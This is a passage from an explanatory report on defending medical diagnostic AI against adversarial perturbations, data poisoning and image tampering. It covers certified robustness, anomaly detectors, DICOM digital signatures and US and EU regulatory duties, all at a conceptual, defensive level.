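If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, R is about 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by one grey level gives an L2 distance of 224/255, or 0.88, which is already outside the guarantee. In a 1,024 by 1,024 image, the same change gives a distance of 4.0. Developers can increase σ to extend the guarantee, but Goli and Farnia (2024) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* that strong noise makes the image hard to see, which limits how far R can grow for large images.

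The certificate applies only to the smoothed model's answer on one scan, and it does not establish that the answer is correct. If the model consistently misses a tumour, the certificate guarantees that the model will still miss it after any small change to the scan. The certificate also does not cover poisoned training data or edits larger than R, which include most content tampering.

The guarantee is also statistical, because the program estimates p_A from a sample. To claim that p_A is at least 0.99 with a 0.1% risk of error, it needs about 690 noisy copies of the scan, and the model must give the same answer for all of them. At that risk, up to about 100 of every 100,000 scans could receive wrong certificates. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the method's main weakness. Buyers cannot assume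 that a certified product is secure, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues.

Medical work on certificates is recent. *CalCErt* (October 2026) extends them to a model's stated confidence, so that an attacker cannot covertly change how often a "90% certain" diagnosis is correct. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. It adds noise only to the image, so its certificate does not protect against a malicious instruction in the text.

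### Comparing new data with the patient's history

When a record covers many hours, a detector can also check whether the sequence makes sense. In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the same 48-hour intensive-care records that Sun and colleagues attacked. The network reads each record forwards and backwards. Because it learned only from genuine records, it should rebuild a typical course of illness well and an artificial one badly.

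RADAR raises an alarm if any of three measures is too high:

- the difference between the original and rebuilt records
- the difference between the mortality model's predictions for the two records
- the mortality model's uncertainty about the rebuilt record

RADAR caught more than 90% of the stronger attacks with thresholds that let 95% of genuine records pass. If the 95% applies to each measure separately, as part of the paper suggests, up to 15% of genuine records could trigger at least one alarm. Most of RADAR's detection ability came from its uncertainty measure, so spotting implausible histories contributed less than the design suggests.

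The researchers also built a stealthier attack, which keeps the altered record closer to the original. RADAR detected it less often than it detected older attacks that made changes of the same size. This only partly tests RADAR against an adaptive attacker, because the attack was designed to evade autoencoders in general and was not optimised against RADAR's three measures. Detection improved as the changes grew, and many of the tests used larger changes than an attacker may need. On average, the stealthier attacks flipped a prediction with a total change of 0.52 to 0.79, while the detection tests went up to 1.5 (apparently on the same scale).

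When RADAR flags a record, it reverses the mortality prediction, because there are only two possible answers. The researchers report no overall loss of accuracy on genuine records. But the rule is risky for individual patients, because a false alarm can turn a correct prediction of death into a prediction of survival. Asking a clinician to review flagged records would be safer.

Detectors of tampered input may raise false alarms most often for the patients who most need attention. Internal bleeding can lower a patient's blood pressure and raise their heart rate within an hour, and a detector that has learned the usual course of a hospital stay may mistake these changes for tampering. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating, and that a detector wrongly flags 20% of them but only 3.3% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, which looks acceptable, but 20 of the 50 false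 alarms concern deteriorating patients.

A check that compares a new scan with the prior exam has the same problem. In Zhou and colleagues' mammograms, a woman's two exams differed more on average if she had cancer, so an alarm for unusually large changes would go off more often for women with cancer. It would also tend to miss Zhou and colleagues' attack on these women, which used altered exams chosen to be close to the prior ones.

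It would be more useful to check for changes that illness cannot cause. For example, a surgically removed kidney may reappear in the next scan, or the ribs may be shaped like someone else's. In a blood test, the pH may be inconsistent with the bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. Apart from clerical errors, such contradictions should be rare in genuine data, so alarms based on them would be easier to take seriously. These checks could detect a swapped scan or a careless edit, but not a small false tumour added to a genuine scan.

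### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it addresses | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Test against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbations like those in training | From no loss to about 12 points lost | None, as it flags nothing | Yes |
| Noise detector | Faint perturbations, but not patches | Unchanged | 3.0% | None reported |
| Filtered-ViT | Patches | Unclear | None | None described |
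| Diffusion purification | Faint perturbations | About 5 points lost in a non-medical test | None | Varies, often weak |
| Ensemble | Attacks that fool only a minority of its models | Depends on the models | None, unless disagreement counts as an alarm | No medical figures here |
| Randomised smoothing | Any perturbation within distance R | Tends to fall as noise increases | None | Not needed within R |
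| RADAR | Altered intensive-care records | Little change | 5%, perhaps up to 15% | Partial |

Adversarial training passes the last test almost automatically because it has no separate component to evade, so an ordinary white-box attack already uses everything there is to know about the defence. The detectors' reported results are better partly because the attackers in their tests knew less. For faint perturbations, adversarial training is the best-supported choice where it reduces accuracy only slightly, as on chest X-rays. Where it lowers accuracy by 10 points or more, it would cause extra misdiagnoses every day, and a hospital would need good reason to expect an attack before accepting that.

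## How can hospitals, manufacturers and regulators keep diagnostic data trustworthy?

A detector working from the pixels alone can only estimate whether someone altered them, but a hospital can check directly when the scanner provides evidence of what it recorded. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format for medical images, lets a scanner attach a digital signature to each file. The signature provides provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it.

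### How a signature reveals an edit

The scanner first runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different number. The scanner then uses a secret number d, its private key, to turn the hash h into a signature s:

s = hᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can check the signature with two public numbers, e and n, by testing whether

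sᵉ mod n = h′

where h′ is the hash of the file they received.

Take n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, and suppose the scan's hash is 4. The signature is 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. To check it, the archive calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If someone erases a tumour and the edited file has a hash of 5, the numbers no longer match. The forger would need d to make a new signature. Anyone can work out d when n is 33, but in real systems n typically has more than 600 digits. (They also pad the hash before signing it.)

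NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the DICOM standard, requires a certificate that names the device or manufacturer that owns the key. Each hospital decides how to issue and verify certificates. The standard still allows two outdated hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. Someone who prepared such a pair could get the harmless file signed and later substitute the other. This weakness would not help an intruder alter an existing scan, because matching a hash that is already fixed is much harder.

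### From the scanner to the next exam

If a CT scanner digitally signs a lung scan before sending it to the archive, the archive can recalculate the scan's hash and compare it with the signed one to detect whether someone added a tumour on the way. If an intruder edits the stored file later, the next program that checks it will find the change.

Legitimate processing, such as lossy compression or resizing, also breaks the signature, so the product should verify it before altering the image. If the product saves a new image, it can sign that image with its own key and include the original's hash, so that staff can trace the new file to the original. It can also sign its diagnosis, which would reveal any change made to the result on its way back to the hospital.

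A technician or physician can add a separate authorisation signature, which, according to NEMA, is linked to their identity through a login or smart card. The signature records who approved the data but does not show that their reading was correct.

A longitudinal model may use a signed scan as the prior exam three years later. The signature can still show that the pixels are unchanged, but by then someone may have stolen the scanner's key and used it to sign forgeries. A certified timestamp from an outside service helps distinguish the original from these forgeries, because a forgery signed this year cannot have a genuine timestamp from three years ago. Hospitals can also sign scans already in their archives, but this proves only that nobody has altered them since they were signed.

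### What a valid signature can't show

A scanner controlled by an attacker will digitally sign false images. A device will also sign a false image if someone puts a patterned sticker on a retinal camera or alters raw MRI data before reconstruction.

An attacker could also delete the signature. The edited file then looks like any unsigned scan, so the hospital has to flag unsigned files from machines that should sign them. A signature covers only the fields the signer selected. If the patient's name isn't one of them, someone could attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient without invalidating the signature. If someone deletes a whole exam, the signatures on the remaining files stay valid, so checking them won't expose the deletion.

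Digital signatures would help detect entirely fabricated X-rays, which have fooled radiologists, because an image generator does not have a hospital scanner's signing key. But courts, insurers and other recipients would have to require a signature.

It is unclear whether many hospitals use digital signatures on medical images, because no published survey seems to show how many scanners sign their images or how many archives check the signatures. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents code for the scanner's signature in a free DICOM toolkit, but NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) states that even a product that supports this signature does not have to add one to its files.

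### Other ways to protect a scan

| Measure | What it offers | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Reveals later changes to the signed data | Control the scanner, or remove the signature where staff accept unsigned files |
| Watermark | Reveals some changes to the pixels, or shows the image's origin | Make edits that the watermark survives, or steal its key |
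| Encrypted transfer | Stops outsiders from reading or secretly changing a scan in transit | Alter it before it leaves or after it arrives |
| Access log | Shows which account opened or changed a file, and when | Use a colleague's account or delete the log |
| Independent copy | Reveals a difference and allows staff to restore the original | Alter the scan before the hospital copies it |

A watermark is a code hidden in an image's pixels. A fragile watermark breaks when the pixels change and can show where the edit is, but ordinary compression breaks it too. A robust watermark survives compression and can remain after someone exports the image to a format that discards the DICOM signature. It may also survive an edit that removes a small tumour, so it is better evidence of where the image came from than of whether it has been altered. Both kinds change the image slightly, so developers should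 check that their model is still accurate on watermarked scans.

Encrypting scans in transit would have blocked the interception that Mirsky and colleagues carried out in a hospital, provided the archive also verified the scanner's identity. It does not protect files stored in the archive.

Logs help investigators work out when tampering began and which scans or model versions they can still trust. An intruder with administrator rights could erase them, so a copy should go to a separate system. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months. That may be too short for data poisoning, which Abtahi and colleagues estimate could take longer to detect.

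Independent copies are especially useful for prior exams, because years may pass before anyone opens them again. The copy must not update automatically, or a tampered scan will overwrite the good one. A cheaper option is to keep only the files' hashes on a separate system. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 10 million files take up 320 megabytes. Hashes cannot restore a scan, but they can show which files have changed. A hospital that has them would not have to pay the kind of ransom Cuocolo described, in which an attacker charges to reveal which scans are genuine.

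### What the United States asks of manufacturers

The binding US duties are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to companies that seek permission to market a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets this broadly, and even a USB port can count as a way to connect. The manufacturer must:

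- submit a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release fixes on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones

The rest of the guidance is mostly recommendations. The February 2026 version is a modest revision. It replaced references to the FDA's old quality-system rules with references to the new ones, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The agency recommends testing with malformed and unexpected inputs, having independent testers try to break in, and repeating security tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year. It also recommends analyzing how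 one attack could harm many patients. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once, but the same analysis would apply to a poisoned model installed in many hospitals.

Tests with malformed inputs could easily miss an adversarial attack, because they typically look for crashes and other faulty behaviour. A perturbed X-ray is a valid file, so the product will open it and process it normally, but return the wrong diagnosis.

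The FDA addresses the problem more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. The FDA intends the final version to cover what manufacturers should submit about a device and how they should design and maintain it. But the agency put the final version on the lower-priority list in its fiscal 2026 plans and does not appear to have published it by December 2026.

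### What Article 15 requires in Europe, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to AI-specific attacks. These include data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and attacks on confidentiality.

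None of this yet binds the manufacturer of an AI medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed in July, postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use must comply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That list includes emergency patient triage, so some triage software may have to comply eight months before other medical AI.

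Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. An X-ray model launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. This gives its manufacturer a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the model more robust. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so it may matter a great deal whether public hospitals count as public authorities.

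The requirements could also change before they apply. Manufacturers objected to satisfying both the AI Act and the EU's existing device laws, but the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that EU governments succeeded in keeping both sets of duties. However, the July law allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal to make device law the primary framework.

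On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants the Commission to write rules tailored to medical AI. Its position is not law. If the new rules mention only cybersecurity in general, the explicit references to poisoning and adversarial examples could be lost.

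| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Minimum adversarial-robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | In force for new applications | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, but not binding | None |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to AI medical devices from August 2028 | None |

The measures FDA recommends tracking are the share of known vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has fixed, how long each fix took, and how long each fix took to reach devices in use. These suit ordinary software flaws better than a model's weakness to perturbations, which the manufacturer can usually reduce only by retraining the model and may never remove. In Europe, technical standards may eventually supply a number, since Article 15 asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

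### Updates and monitoring

A manufacturer may want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, to improve its accuracy or fix a weakness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how to get such changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

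The AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer planned and documented them at the first assessment, but other substantial modifications require one. The Parliament's health committee also wants to exempt some device updates from a full reassessment.

Faster updates let manufacturers fix weaknesses sooner, but each round of retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the data. Ordinary tests miss backdoors, so the update plan should also cover where the new training data came from and who could alter it. The manufacturer should keep earlier versions of the model in case it needs to restore one.

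Once a product is on sale, section 524B requires manufacturers to follow their plan for addressing vulnerabilities, and EU device law requires them to monitor safety and performance. The AI Act adds a monitoring duty for high-risk systems, but that duty should have no practical effect on medical devices until 2028. None of these duties guarantees that anyone will notice an attack that affects only a few patients.

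Hospitals could look for such attacks more directly by running some scans through the model again. Each rerun would use the signed original from the archive and the same version of the model. If the new result differed from the stored one, someone might have altered the scan on its way to the model or rewritten the answer. (Some models vary slightly from run to run, so the comparison would need a tolerance.)

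Suppose an attacker interferes with 10 scans a year. If the hospital reruns a random 1% of all its scans, the chance of including at least one of the 10 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If it reruns 30%, the chance is 97%. This check looks for altered files or answers without comparing patients with one another, so it should raise fewer of the privacy concerns that discourage hospitals from looking for poisoned records. It would not detect a backdoor, or a perturbation already in the image when the scanner signed it.

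### Should regulators require adversarial testing?

The main argument for requiring security tests is that ordinary validation does not measure this weakness. FDA's guidance explains that a fault seen only occasionally in normal use may be acceptable, but an attacker can look for it and trigger it continuously. Hospitals can seldom do this testing because they lack the model's parameters, whereas a manufacturer can test once for all its customers.

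The test need not take much computing. A 25-step PGD attack on 10,000 images takes roughly as much as 25 rounds of training on those images. Designing a good adaptive attack against a product with several defences would take more skill and time, and the paperwork could take more effort than designing or running the attack.

Manufacturers object particularly to the paperwork. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses the example of software that looks for cancer in tissue samples to argue that a separate AI assessment would repeat existing device checks without making patients safer. This is a fair objection to assessing the same clinical evidence twice, but a weaker one to adversarial testing, which clinical studies don't normally include. Regulators could add adversarial testing to the existing device assessment.

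A stronger objection to focusing on adversarial attacks is that other failures already hurt people. The FDA points to WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that affected hospitals and devices around the world, and to a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. Faulty glucose sensors have been associated with hundreds of serious injuries without any attacker, while no one has confirmed a malicious attack on a deployed clinical model. A hospital with limited money should therefore pay first for encrypted connections, restricted access, separate backups and checks on ordinary model errors. Most of these measures also make adversarial attacks harder. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) also calls for more robust training and safeguards throughout a system's life.

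The priorities of hospitals and manufacturers need not conflict, because hospitals pay for their networks and manufacturers pay to test their models, though hospitals will bear some of the testing cost through higher prices. The stronger case is for requiring manufacturers to run adversarial tests and publish the results, including perturbation sizes, what the attacker knew and the model's accuracy on clean images.

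A compulsory minimum score would be harder to justify. Regulators would have to choose one perturbation limit for very different kinds of scan, and manufacturers could tune their products to the official attack. Some might also reach the score through adversarial training that makes the model less accurate on ordinary patients. A minimum score makes more sense for systems that act without a clinician reading the scan, such as an automatic detector of diabetic eye disease, because nobody is likely to catch an error before it affects the patient's care.
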